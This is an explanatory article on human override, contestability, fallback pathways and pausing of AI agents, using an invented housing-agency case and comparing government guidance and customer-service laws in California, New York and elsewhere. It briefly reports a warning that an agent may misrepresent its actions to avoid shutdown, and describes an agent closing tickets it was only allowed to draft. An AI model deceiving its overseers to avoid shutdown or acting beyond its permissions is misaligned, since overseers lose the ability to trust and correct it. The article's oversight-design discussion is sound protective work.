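# Human override and alternative pathways for AI services: reaching a person, contesting decisions and working on when an agent is paused

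## What are human override and alternative pathways?

Human override is the power of an authorised person to pause, correct, reverse or shut down what an AI system does. An alternative pathway is a way to get the same service, or do the same work, without the AI system. Both become pressing when an organisation hands work to an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to act towards a goal with limited step-by-step instruction. Such agents answer customers, decide claims and do office work. People affected by their work may want to speak to someone, dispute a decision or report that an agent is behaving oddly, and the organisation's staff need a way to keep working when the agent stops.

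### A housing agency and its agent

In an invented case, a public housing agency runs an AI agent that answers tenants by chat and telephone, decides applications for a rent rebate (a rent cut for low-income households), and opens, schedules and closes repair requests. The agent refuses one tenant's rebate application because it counts a one-off insurance payout as regular income. In the same week, it closes another tenant's request about a leaking ceiling because it has matched the request to a finished job in the flat upstairs. A housing officer notices repair requests dropping off her list too early and tells her manager. The agency then pauses the agent, which means it stops the agent's actions for now and may restart it later. The chat stops replying, and some forty rebate applications sit half processed in a queue that the officers have not worked by hand for a year.

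The people in this case have four separate needs. The refused tenant may first want to reach a person, since the chat only repeats the refusal. She also wants to contest the decision, that is, to challenge it as wrong and ask for a review. The officer, who has no decision of her own to dispute, needs a way to report unexpected behaviour to someone who can look into it. As soon as the agent is paused, everyone needs the service or the work to continue, including the man with the leaking ceiling, tenants who have not yet applied for anything, and the officers facing the queue.

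### The parties and the terms

Definitions of an AI agent vary, according to Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) for New South Wales state agencies. Simple agents follow rules and can take few actions, while others plan and select tools independently. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber agency, and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the usual parts of an agentic system: a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots), external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Designers intend the system to run without continuous human intervention.

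A chatbot that only writes text can give a tenant a wrong answer, which may harm her if she acts on it. The housing agency's agent has tools, so by the time anyone reads what it wrote, it has already changed a record in the repair database, and stopping the agent does not undo that change.

The housing agency is the deployer, the organisation that runs an AI system in its own service. The developer builds the model or system that the deployer uses. One organisation can be both. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), from the Australian government, divides developers into those who train models and those who build systems around them. So two companies may have built the agent that tenants chat with, and the agency may be able to stop the agent but not repair it.

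An affected person is anyone an AI system makes or shapes a decision about, whether or not they use the system. If the refused tenant lives with an adult son whose wages count towards the household's income, the refusal affects the son too, even though he never used the chat. The National AI Centre uses a wider term, "affected stakeholder", which also includes organisations, communities and other systems.

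Human override can apply to a single output or to the whole system. An officer can reverse the refused rebate or halt the agent altogether. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output separately from the ability to interrupt the system with a stop button so that it halts in a safe state. In practice, different people may well hold these two powers. A housing officer who may change a single rebate usually should not switch off the agent for the whole city, and the engineer who can switch it off may have no authority over rebates.

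A handoff is the transfer of a case from an AI agent to a person, along with the information that person needs to continue it. The tenant can start one by asking for a human, and the agent can start one too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents, by default, stop and escalate to human reviewers in uncertain situations. That default might have sent the insurance payout to an officer before any refusal went out, but only if the system had flagged the payout as uncertain.

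A fallback is the alternative pathway that takes over when the AI system fails or somebody stops it. A paper form at the agency's front desk is always an alternative pathway, but it is a fallback only if the desk can cope on a day when every tenant needs it. A fallback does not have to be a person. An ordinary web form that sends repair requests to a shared inbox would work for a while. Redress puts things right after a wrong decision, for example through a new decision, repayment or compensation.

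### Approving each action, or watching

Organisations keep people involved in an agent's work in two main ways. A person can approve each action before the agent carries it out, which is called having a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the agent acts on its own while a person monitors it and can step in. The Digital Transformation Agency uses both terms in its *Agentic AI addendum*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI. It requires government agencies to oversee their agents through one model or the other.

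For the tenants, the difference is mostly timing. If an officer must approve every refusal, she has a chance to spot the insurance payout before the tenant hears anything. If she only watches a screen of closed repair requests, the ceiling job has already been closed when she notices. She can reopen it, but the plumber may have taken another booking by then. Monitoring therefore depends on someone noticing in time and on staff being able to undo the action. Approval takes staff time on every case and is prone to what the AI Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. An officer who approves three hundred refusals a day may be formally in the loop without really reviewing them.

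A deployer can mix the two. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require prior human approval for those with high impact. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Following this advice, the housing agency might require approval for rebate refusals and let the agent manage repair bookings under observation. The same guidance would confine agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so it is doubtful whether an agent should handle rebate decisions at all. Classifying actions by type can also miss serious cases. Closing a repair request is usually harmless enough to need no approval, but not when water is coming through a ceiling.

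Neither model gives the tenant anyone to talk to. The officer who approves refusals works for the agency, reviews a file and may never speak to the tenant. An organisation can truthfully say that a human checks every decision and still give the public no way to reach that human.

### One principle, four needs

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is an early government white paper on automated systems. The last of its five principles, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", covers nearly all aspects of human override and alternative pathways. Under that principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a human alternative, where appropriate. They should also have timely access to a person who can consider and remedy the problem if the system fails or makes an error, or if they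 want to appeal. The document's scope includes housing and government benefits. The Office described it as non-binding and not US government policy, and it creates no enforceable rights. It belongs to a former administration, and the text is now on an archive site that no one updates.

The White House Blueprint remains useful for its examples, which show how different the need for an alternative pathway can be from the need for an override. In one, a building manager lets a resident in when an automated card reader fails, which gives the resident another way in without overriding the reader. In another, hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's and blocked her pain medication. Even after she tracked down the explanation, her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief. Her case shows that reaching a person may not help, even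 when the facts are on the patient's side, but it is a single press story and doesn't show how common such refusals are.

A helpline at the housing agency could fail in the same way. If the officer who answers agrees that the insurance payout was not income but cannot change the rebate record, the tenant will still pay full rent next month. The White House therefore set a demanding test for effective human consideration. The reviewer's new decision has to take effect in every component of the automated system, the consequences of the earlier decision have to be reversed, and safeguards should keep the same error out of later decisions. To meet the second condition, the agency would have to refund the rent the tenant overpaid while the refusal stood, because correcting her record would not return that money.

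The deployer can override an AI system, while a person affected by one of its decisions can contest that decision. When the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced its standard for agents in June, it described the people who may adjust, pause or stop a system as authorised personnel, and a tenant will never be one of them. But she knows something they don't, that the payout came once and will not come again. Contesting the decision lets her tell the people who can correct it. She can only do that if she knows there is something to contest, so the Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability* guidance advises government bodies to tell people when an AI system materially influenced an action with a legal or significant effect on them, and how they can challenge it. Whether she also has a legal right to a review depends on where she lives and what kind of decision it is.

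The stop button protects tenants from further wrong refusals, but it does not reverse those already issued, and it also stops repair bookings and correct rebate decisions. A tenant whose boiler fails an hour after the pause is worse off than one whose boiler failed the day before. If the agency has no other way to take repair requests, a manager who suspects a fault also has a strong reason to leave the agent running while she checks. If a working telephone desk can take the requests, she can stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

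Reporting is easy to confuse with contesting because the same message can do both. When the second tenant writes that his request has disappeared and his ceiling still leaks, he wants his request reopened. His message is also evidence that the agent matches requests to the wrong jobs, which may have happened to thirty other households. The agency needs to reopen his request so that his ceiling gets repaired, and send the developer a fault report so that other affected households aren't left waiting for a plumber. These tasks call for different skills and often different staff.

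The agency could meet all four needs with a single telephone line instead of four departments, provided the officer who answers can see the case, get the decision reviewed, log a fault and take a repair request by hand. A line whose staff can only see the case would look the same from outside.

Australia's National AI Centre published guidance on 21 October 2025, three years after the Blueprint, that lists contestability channels, human override points and alternative pathways as separate actions, whereas the Blueprint grouped them together. The version for organisations that are new to AI or use it in low-risk ways places contestability channels and override points among the actions for getting started, and alternative pathways among the next steps. An organisation that follows this order strictly could be able to stop its agent before it has worked out how to manage without it.

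## What does government guidance ask of organisations that run AI agents?

The National AI Centre also publishes a more detailed version of its guidance for organisations that build or customise AI systems or use them in complex or higher-risk ways. The housing agency is one of these organisations because its agent decides how much rent people pay. Of the detailed version's six practices, two matter most here. The second, on understanding impacts, covers complaints, challenges and redress, and the sixth, on human control, covers intervention and shutdown.

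The National AI Centre presents these practices as best-practice guidance for industry, but it also lists general Australian laws that may apply to AI harms. One is negligence, which can arise when an organisation fails to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. A tenant's lawyer could cite the guidance as evidence of what steps are reasonable, though a court would not have to agree.

### Complaints, challenges and redress

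Under clause 2.2.1, the organisation should set up, document and publicise a process through which anyone the system might affect can raise a concern, challenge an outcome or ask for a remedy, and get a response. The organisation should also work out what different people need to contest something, including accessibility needs. At the housing agency, a dispute form that opens only inside the chat would not be enough for a tenant who cannot type. Employees are stakeholders too, so the housing officer who saw repair requests disappearing could use the same process, although a complaints process is an unusual place to report a fault.

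Under clause 2.2.2, the system itself should have built-in ways for people to understand, challenge and appeal its decisions, available to users at the appropriate time during an interaction. The refused tenant might see a link directly under the refusal for disputing the decision. Her son never opens the chat, so he would not see the link and would depend on the process in clause 2.2.1.

The National AI Centre marks clauses 2.2.2 and 2.2.3 as particularly relevant to developers, but deployers still need to consider them. Under clause 2.2.3, deployers should have a way to report unexpected behaviour, performance concerns and actual harm. A housing agency that buys a finished product probably can't add a dispute link by itself, and it may learn only after signing that the supplier never built one. Clause 1.2.1 could help it find this out earlier, because it calls for organisations to document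 who in the supply chain is responsible for human intervention, fault reports and contested outcomes.

Deployers' matching task, in clause 4.3.3, is to tell developers about faults, failures and incidents. The agency can see that a repair request has closed too early, but it may need the developer to find out why.

Clause 2.2.4 deals with the helpline officer who agrees with a tenant but cannot change her record. Under the clause, people who review feedback should be able to trigger redress "where there is an obligation to do so". If no law or agency policy requires a refund of overpaid rent, the clause gives the officer no power to start one. The National AI Centre also does not specify whether a disputed decision should stand during the review. If it does, the tenant has to pay the full rent next month.

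Under clause 2.3.1, organisations should monitor what people contest in order to find systemic problems. Five disputes over refused insurance payouts, for example, would give the agency reason to check the refusals that nobody disputed.

### Stopping the agent and working without it

Clause 6.1.1 calls for accountability, capability and human oversight for as long as the system runs. Under clause 6.1.2, developers should build in ways for people to intervene while the system is running. Clause 6.1.3 adds measures against systemic risks and emerging capabilities, such as pausing a system or controlling its access to tools. Under clause 6.1.4, anyone who oversees or uses the system should get training in how it fails and when to step in. In practice, the deployer provides someone who knows when to use the stop control that the developer supplies.

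In some cases, tool controls would suit the housing agency better than a full pause. If the agent is closing the wrong repair requests, the manager could stop it from closing requests but let it keep opening them. A tenant whose boiler fails could then still report it in the chat.

The next four clauses come under the heading "Decommission when appropriate". Clause 6.2.1 covers planning. The organisation should decide what would justify terminating the system, when someone should intervene and who would be in charge. It should establish whether the system is essential to critical infrastructure or service delivery, and assess how a shutdown would affect end users and any other systems that rely on the model, its data or its outputs. It should also set a timetable that limits disruption and decide which records to keep.

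Under clause 6.2.2, the organisation should tell employees, customers and other organisations in the supply chain about a shutdown within a reasonable timeframe, and give them a channel for raising concerns and getting support. Under clause 6.2.3, it determines whether it needs to provide an alternative system or process to fill any gaps.

Clause 6.2.4 covers more than its heading suggests. Organisations should maintain alternative pathways for critical functions so that operations can continue if an AI system malfunctions or goes offline. A malfunction may come without notice, so a manager who puts off the decommissioning clauses until the agent nears retirement may have no alternative pathway when the agent starts closing the wrong repair requests. Under clause 6.2.3 the organisation decides whether it needs an alternative, but under clause 6.2.4 it should maintain one, which means keeping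 it in working order while the agent runs normally.

### Which functions are critical?

Clause 6.2.4 depends on the phrase "critical functions", which the National AI Centre does not define in the practices. The phrase might cover only services like power grids and hospitals, or it could extend to anything customers might miss if it stopped. Organisations can use the questions in clause 6.2.1 about service delivery and dependent systems as a working test of which functions are critical, although the National AI Centre did not write them for that purpose.

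On this test, a function is critical if losing the agent for as long as an outage might plausibly last would have either of these effects:

- someone goes without a service in a way that catching up later would not put right
- another system or team that relies on the agent's output stops or goes wrong.

The test applies to each function separately, since one agent may have several. At the housing agency, taking reports of leaks is critical within hours, because water ruins a flat and a later visit does not undo the damage. Answering questions about office opening hours is not critical. Rebate applications can be critical, even though the agent can backdate a rebate and a three-week wait therefore looks harmless. Suppose the rent-collection system reads the agent's decisions on the last day of each month and charges full rent to every tenant without a decision. A pause that starts the day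 before then costs tenants money almost at once, and some of them cannot wait for a refund. The manager could easily miss this if she looked only at the rebate queue, but she would find it by checking which systems depend on the agent.

Two of the National AI Centre's risk factors help with doubtful cases. One is whether people would find it difficult to contest the harm or get redress. The other is whether a long time would pass after a failure before someone responsible recognised the harm. The second factor applies to a wrongly closed repair request, because the request looks finished until the tenant complains.

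The answers remain a matter of judgement, and the organisation that makes the judgement also pays for the fallback, so it has a reason to find few critical functions. Expressing the result in hours makes it easier to challenge. For example, if the agency writes down that repairs can go without the agent for four hours, a plumber or a tenants' group can dispute the figure. The agency should also repeat the test from time to time, because losing the agent for a day would have mattered little when its officers still worked the rebate queue by hand, but matters more after they have gone a year without practice.

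### Guidance for governments' own agents

The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI separates what federal agencies must do from what they should do. They must make a human accountable for agents' decisions (criterion AGT.1.1), provide effective human oversight (AGT.1.2) and explain how the system reaches decisions (AGT.1.3). They should set up an orchestration layer, software that assigns tasks to agents and manages errors (AGT.1.4), and manage what agents remember (AGT.2.1).

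Criterion AGT.1.2 covers keeping a human in or on the loop, real-time monitoring, human review at key stages and human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions. Under it, agencies also document how cases escalate and make sure that escalations to humans are accessible. This is the closest the criterion comes to giving the public a right to reach a person, and it includes no procedure for contesting a decision. The explanations in criterion AGT.1.3 could indirectly help people contest decisions, since a tenant who learns that the agent counted her insurance payout as income knows what to dispute. But most of the explanations it suggests are technical records, such as logs of a model's reasoning, which a tenant is unlikely to see.

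The Australian Government's overview of the addendum also says agencies should monitor agents closely enough to take fallback actions in time, and should have kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state. The overview puts the shutdown controls under decommissioning, as the National AI Centre's guidance does, although an agency might need them in an agent's first week of operation.

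The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* adds two principles for federal departments that use agents. Under bounded autonomy, an agent works within explicit limits on its data, tools and permissions, and where possible it can only read and draft until someone grants it more permissions. Under recoverability, staff can pause or stop the agent and quickly return it to a safe state. To make that possible, the department logs everything the agent does in a system the agent cannot change.

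Canada's rule on approvals is stricter than a list of high-impact actions. A person should first confirm any agent action that changes a system's state, such as sending a message, approving a payment or updating a record, unless the action both has a demonstrably low expected impact and is trivial to reverse. Reopening a repair request takes seconds, but the agency could not show that closing a request about a leaking ceiling has a low impact. Under the rule, an officer should therefore have confirmed the closure that caused the trouble.

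A person who approves an agent's actions might have to review hundreds of harmless ones. The Government of Canada asks departments to build in human checkpoints and resource them. Departments should plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it, and how to address the fatigue of people who approve actions all day. When the person accountable for an agent leaves, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else explicitly takes over.

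The pause mechanism has to sit outside the agent. One reason is that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in their joint guidance. A more ordinary reason is that an agent stuck in a loop may never process an instruction to stop. In a case study in the Canadian guide, staff have a stop button for a service agent that closed tickets when it should only have drafted replies.

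The Government of Canada also recommends that human experts occasionally do the agent's tasks by hand, to compare results and see whether the people or the agent need retraining. At the housing agency, this would show whether any staff still know how to assess a rebate.

The guide doesn't set out a way for members of the public to reach a person or dispute a decision. Canada has contingency and recourse duties in a separate instrument, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Government of Canada tells public servants always to consult on whether the directive applies before they use an agent. In the United States, Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21 covers high-impact AI in federal agencies. Both instruments concern a national government's own systems, so they would not help a private insurer's customers.

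### Guidance for organisations in general

Singapore launched a framework on agentic AI for organisations of all kinds on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry (MDDI)'s *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)'s *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates from May and was updated in June. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

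IMDA is more direct than the Australian and Canadian guidance about reaching a person. It says organisations should tell users how to contact the people responsible for an agent, so that users can alert them if the agent malfunctions or if they are dissatisfied with a decision. One contact can therefore serve three of the four needs, though IMDA does not specify what that person must be able to do. The advice also covers only people who interact with an agent, so it again leaves out the tenant's son. Some consumer laws deal with human contact more directly.

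IMDA recommends denying an action by default when it needs approval and no supervisor can be reached. This is sensible for a rebate refusal, which can wait until morning, but less so for an emergency plumber. If the agency requires approval for call-outs above a certain price and the duty officer doesn't answer at two in the morning, no plumber is sent and the water keeps running. Denial by default stops part of the service, so it needs a fallback as much as a full pause does.

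IMDA suggests matching the response to the severity of the fault. Staff can review low-priority alerts at a scheduled time, while a more serious alert may halt the agent until a person has assessed it. In a catastrophic malfunction, organisations should consider terminating the agent and using fallback solutions. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did. This weakens one method the Australian Government suggests under AGT.1.3, which is to record that reasoning.

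IMDA wants organisations to audit their human reviewers as well, for instance by tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes. A low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without looking or that the agent is usually right, and you can't tell which from the rate alone.

In the framework, IMDA also warns of a risk to business continuity: as agents take over entry-level tasks, staff may forget how to carry out critical processes by hand. It advises organisations to identify the core capabilities of each job and give people enough training and practice to maintain them.

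One of IMDA's case studies describes a careful deployment that still leaves out continuity. Dayos, an enterprise software company, replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. It first scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review at each step was realistic. The agent now resolves about 60 per cent of tickets, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

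Retiring the old ticketing system took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences. The IMDA case study explains how Dayos corrects the agent's mistakes, but not how an employee would get a password reset while the agent is down. The retired system might have served as the fallback.

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cyber agency, announced joint security-focused guidance for governments, critical infrastructure and industry from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. They recommend that people be able to interrupt an agent during a task and reverse its actions afterwards. Monitoring should be able to trigger a pause, and an agent's permissions should shrink automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. Organisations should also be able to roll an agent back to an earlier version known to be good.

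The six agencies recommend limiting the effects of a failure through failover (switching to a standby system) and graceful degradation (keeping some of an agent's functions when others fail). With graceful degradation, the housing agent might lose its rebate tools but continue to take repair requests. Failover works well when a server goes down, but if the standby is a copy of the same agent, it will repeat the insurance-payout error. Both measures also rely on software, so neither replaces a way of working without the agent.

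The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also calls for tested procedures to detect, contain and recover from agent compromise, where an attacker gains control of an agent. Wrongly refusing a tenant does not count as compromise, and the guidance does not cover appeals or redress.

### The instruments side by side

The table compares the five guidance documents on the four needs.

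| Instrument | Who it is for | Force | Reaching a person | Contesting a decision | Reporting odd behaviour | Continuing without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Centre, detailed guidance | Organisations that develop or deploy AI in Australia | Best-practice guidance | A process for raising concerns and getting a response | A process, mechanisms in the system, and redress where an obligation exists | Deployers report to developers | Alternative pathways for critical functions |
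| Australian Government, agentic AI addendum | Australian Government agencies | "Must" for AGT.1.1 to 1.3, "should" for AGT.1.4 and 2.1 | Accessible escalations to humans | Explanations of decisions, but no appeal procedure in AGT.1.2 | Real-time monitoring and documented escalation | Fallback actions and return to a safe state |
| Government of Canada, agentic AI guide | Federal departments and agencies | Guidance | Escalation among staff | Not in the guide | A named owner, alerts and an escalation path | A recovery plan and occasional work by hand |
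| IMDA, agentic AI framework | Organisations deploying agents in Singapore | Voluntary | Human contact points for users | The same contact points | The same contact points, and feedback from staff | Fallback solutions and training in manual skills |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, joint guidance | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Guidance | Agents escalate to human reviewers | Not covered | Monitoring and tested incident response | Failover, graceful degradation and rollback |

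A deployer that follows only one of these documents will probably overlook someone's needs. The security guidance is detailed about containing a faulty agent but offers nothing for a person the agent has already refused. The National AI Centre's guidance covers both, but in much less technical detail. For the housing agency, the Centre's clauses on complaints and alternative pathways would combine well with Canada's approval rule and external pause.

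### Time limits, staffing and tests

Much of this advice sets no numerical targets. The National AI Centre advises telling people about a shutdown within a "reasonable timeframe" and sets no period for answering a complaint. The Government of Canada suggests measuring the time to pause an agent, the time to fix a problem and the number of affected cases, but gives no target for any of them. IMDA considers how quickly reviewers respond, but its concern is that they respond too fast to have read the material, not how long the affected person waits.

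General guidance can hardly set one time limit for every service, because four hours is too long for a gas leak and needlessly short for most rebate applications. But it could recommend that each organisation set and publish its own limits, which would at least give the tenant a date after which she could complain about the delay.

The guidance has a similar gap on staffing. The National AI Centre says accountable people should have the necessary resources, and Canada asks for an oversight plan, but both are mainly concerned with people who supervise a working agent. Doing the work of a stopped agent takes far more staff. Suppose the housing agent handles 600 requests a day and an officer can handle 40. Two officers might be enough to supervise the agent, but replacing it for a day would take fifteen. The agency would have to know in advance where the other thirteen would come from, or which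 requests could wait.

The most practical omission from the guidance is a test of the fallback. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to test their incident response, and the Government of Canada wants departments to try an agent on worst-case inputs before relying on it. Clause 6.2.4 of the Australian guidance calls for alternative pathways but not for a trial of them. None of these would require the housing agency to switch its agent off for a morning and see whether the telephone desk can take every repair request. Even a short trial would show whether the officers still have working logins for the old rebate queue.

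## When must a service connect a user to a person, and what makes the transfer work?

Most of the guidance lets each organisation set its own waiting times, but California has set a limit by law. From 1 January 2027, a customer of a large business who asks for a person should get one within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day. New York City has proposed its own rule, and several other countries already regulate access to a person in some form. These laws deal mainly with reaching a person, and how the organisation has built the handoff determines what that person can then do for the customer.

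### California's AB 1609

The bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, called it the Right to Human Customer Service Act. A district council of the Communications Workers of America sponsored it, according to *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026), from his office. The union has an obvious interest in call-centre jobs. The bill became law on 28 September 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the full text.

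The law applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It defines a customer as a person whose account address is in California, so it is unclear whether someone without an account is covered, even though the definition of customer service extends to prospective customers. The law excludes public bodies, as well as services, or parts of services, that offer a free option alongside a paid one, so a large social network may have no obligations to its users under it. If the refused tenant lived in California, the law would help her with the big retail chain that sold her a washing machine, but not with the housing agency.

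During regular business hours, the business must offer a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service, including chat and telephone. Commonly understood commands, menu choices or spoken requests are enough. Regular hours are those the business customarily keeps for customer service, and under the statute, they include ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over seven days. A business whose AI agent answers at midnight will therefore usually not have to provide a person until morning.

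When the customer asks for a human representative, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day. After she gets through, it must try to limit each hold to 15 minutes and the total time in holds, waits and escalation queues to one hour. Pharmacies may instead return a call within one business hour.

The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A business also does not have to open a channel that it did not offer on 1 January 2027. A company that closes its telephone line in December 2026 could therefore avoid having to provide one, as long as customers can promptly reach a person another way.

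A business meets the "good faith" standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. The National Law Review, a legal news site, concludes that the law does not impose strict liability for every missed time limit. A 40-minute wait is not necessarily a violation, and a prosecutor would have to look at how the business staffed and designed its service.

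The law also excuses delays caused by unforeseen circumstances or emergencies, including information technology outages. If a retailer's AI agent crashes and thousands of customers ask for a person at once, the retailer can cite the outage. A retailer that pauses its agent because the agent is giving wrong refunds has a weaker argument, since the retailer chose when to pause it. If courts drew that distinction, companies would have a reason to hesitate before pausing a faulty agent.

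Several exemptions limit how far the law serves its original purpose. When Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January, his office argued that people who need housing services, utilities or health care can face serious consequences if they can't reach a person. The enacted law exempts hospitals, even for billing and appointments. It also exempts telephone and water services that comply with certain state utility rules, consumer reporting agencies, and lines that only other businesses use.

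Only a public prosecutor can enforce the law directly, although the National Law Review expects that some customers may try to use a violation as the basis of a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $10,000 is 0.002 per cent of a year's revenue. The penalty will matter only if prosecutors can count each affected customer as a separate violation, and the statute does not make clear how to count violations.

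### Does a fixed time limit make service worse?

The first full version of the bill required services to connect customers to a person within five minutes. In March, the Reason Foundation accepted that customers can struggle to reach a human but called the response times too rigid (*California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots*, 2026). In April, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and other business groups warned in a letter of "massive costs" that would affect both the quality and the price of customer service (CalChamber, 2026). By June the limit was 15 minutes, and CalChamber was still asking legislators to allow for sensitive and complex cases that need careful handling.

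The worry about rushed calls is plausible. Ten representatives who spend twelve minutes on each call can take fifty calls an hour. If they cut each call to eight minutes, they can take seventy-five, and the queue shrinks without the company hiring anyone. Someone with a complicated problem, like the tenant with the insurance payout, is likely to be cut short. AB 1609 limits the wait but contains no measure of whether the call solved anything. The appointment option weakens the objection, because a business with a long queue can offer a time the next day instead of hurrying the people already on the line.

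In its June letter, CalChamber also asked whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute rule, or only one capable of resolving the issue, and whether callbacks would count. The legislature addressed callbacks by adding the appointment provision. The final text requires only a natural person who provides customer service or support, so a business can comply by connecting the customer to someone with no power to help.

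### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that sets no fixed waiting time but is stricter in other ways. It covers AI chatbots, older rule-based chatbots and automated telephone systems, according to the National Law Review. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* points out that the city's announcement listed no size threshold, so small businesses may have to comply.

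Under the New York proposal, businesses would have to tell customers at the outset that they are dealing with an automated system and offer a transfer to a person in a single step, such as a button, a voice command or a menu choice. Customers would not have to go through further automated stages or justify the request, as Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) explains. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could instead tell the customer how to get human help another way, by giving opening hours, a telephone number, a live chat, an email address, a form or a message service with a reply time.

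A business that used an automated system without such a route would face a rebuttable presumption of a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice, which would stand unless the business produced evidence to the contrary. This makes the rule much easier to enforce than California's good-faith standard, under which the prosecutor has to show that the business's effort fell short.

The proposal would also bar a business from advertising customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending people to menus that do not address their inquiries, or answering with irrelevant or wrong information, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The business could not avoid responsibility by blaming the technology.

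Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem. The question is fair, since a tenant whose income is over the limit may feel that a correct refusal is no answer. The words "repeatedly and unreasonably" help a little because they describe a pattern of conduct rather than one unhappy customer. The proposed records would help more. Businesses would keep logs of every covered interaction for three years, along with their disclosures, yearly totals and proof of the alternatives they offered, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). An investigator could search those logs for customers who asked the same question five times, but the business would also have to protect three years of conversations about people's bills and fraud claims.

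Commissioner Samuel Levine, who runs the department, told reporters that companies had hidden behind technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that he feared AI would make this worse (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Consumer advocates and former regulators support the rule for similar reasons.

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that it will work. He thinks human representatives may not resolve customers' problems if they must follow scripts or lack authority, and that the cost of compliance may raise prices. His point about authority is hard to dismiss, because the single-step transfer would not give more power to the housing officer who agrees with the tenant but cannot change her record. But this point supports a stronger rule at least as well as it supports having no rule. A representative who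 must follow a script can also notice that it does not fit the case, and pass the case to someone who is allowed to depart from it.

The effect on prices depends on how many customers ask for a person. Suppose a company with $500 million in revenue handles a million chats a year, one customer in ten asks for a transfer, and each conversation with a person costs the company $6. The transfers would cost $600,000, or 0.12 per cent of revenue. A small shop with no customer service staff cannot spread the cost this way, so New York's lack of a size threshold is a more serious problem than the transfer itself. Supporters respond that customers already bear a burden. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that endless loops of AI answers rob people of their time, money and patience. A rule that shortens the loops shifts some of that burden back to the business.

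Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones within two years, and businesses might also have to compensate customers. A separate bill, the POWER Act, could let customers and non-profit organisations sue. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the rule would not apply to companies under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks, but the National Law Review treats its application to banks as unsettled. CUInsight's *Human touch over tech* reports that a 2024 federal initiative, "Time is Money", would similarly have required financial companies to let customers reach a live person with a single touch.

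Accounts of the timetable conflict. The National Law Review gives 19 November for both the public hearing and the written comment deadline, and La Nación's *Mamdani quiere obligar a las empresas a ofrecer atención humana* gives the same hearing date. Legal 500, in an article of 30 October, gives 18 December for both, which could reflect a postponement or a mistake. The rule was not yet binding on 26 November, when WilmerHale still listed it as a proposal and advised companies to comment before the city settled the text.

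The department's previous rule suggests how long the chatbot rule may take. The department published its "click-to-cancel" rule on subscriptions on 25 March 2026, adopted it largely unchanged on 10 July and put it into effect on 1 October, according to the National Law Review's *NYC Finalizes Click-to-Cancel and Hotel Junk Fees Rules* (2026). At the same pace, the city would adopt the chatbot rule in early February 2027 and start enforcing it in late April.

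### Human contact in other countries

Since 19 June 2026, EU member states have had to apply Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as online loans or insurance policies. If the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot or automated advice, the consumer can ask for and obtain human intervention before signing, and in justified cases afterwards. The directive sets no waiting time. It is mainly meant to help people understand what they are about to sign, so it is more useful to a customer comparing two loans than to one whose insurer has refused a claim.

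The Dutch consumer and data protection authorities went further in a joint statement in October 2025. They said that companies must let customers reach a person instead of a chatbot, must make clear when a chatbot is answering, and must ensure that its answers are not wrong or evasive. The authorities were applying existing law, but they also called for clearer European rules on chatbot design. The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act could contain such rules, but it gives customers no rights yet. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text.

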